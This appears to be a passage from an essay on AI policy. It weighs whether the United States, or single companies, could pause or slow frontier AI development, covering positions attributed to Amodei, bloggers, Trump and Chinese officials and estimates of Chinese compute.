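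*America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that American restraint might slow AI development worldwide nearly as much as a global agreement would, and much sooner. Companies could also delay releasing new abilities while continuing to develop them internally, so that rivals had less to copy. This would protect the American lead but do little about the danger from what companies build internally. The essay describes its argument as speculative.

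Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes a position between these and the opponents of any delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies in democratic countries could slow down together without giving up the American lead, and that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, agreed that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. By Gan's figures, the United States could gain two years by slowing down but not by stopping.

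But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop, calling a pause in AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. A company that stopped alone would lose its position even sooner than a country would, since its domestic competitors are much closer behind. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic gave that reason in June for not calling for one company to pause immediately. It wanted several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others complied.

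Alberto reports that Trump objects even to a slowdown and answered Amodei's proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's response makes it less likely that China would follow an American pause. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But they were reacting to a plan that kept American export controls in place, and China might respond differently to a pause that required nothing of it.

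How long the United States could pause alone depends above all on how much of China's progress is copied. *America First* proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from the public abilities of American ones. Until someone does, the best clue is China's supply of chips. In Gan's calibration, the follower does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. An Anthropic policy paper cited by The Decoder estimates that Huawei's chips would provide computing capacity equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Chinese companies also use smuggled American chips and rent others in foreign data centres, so they probably have more compute than Gan's calibration implies. If they use it well, the United States could pause alone for less than 12 months.
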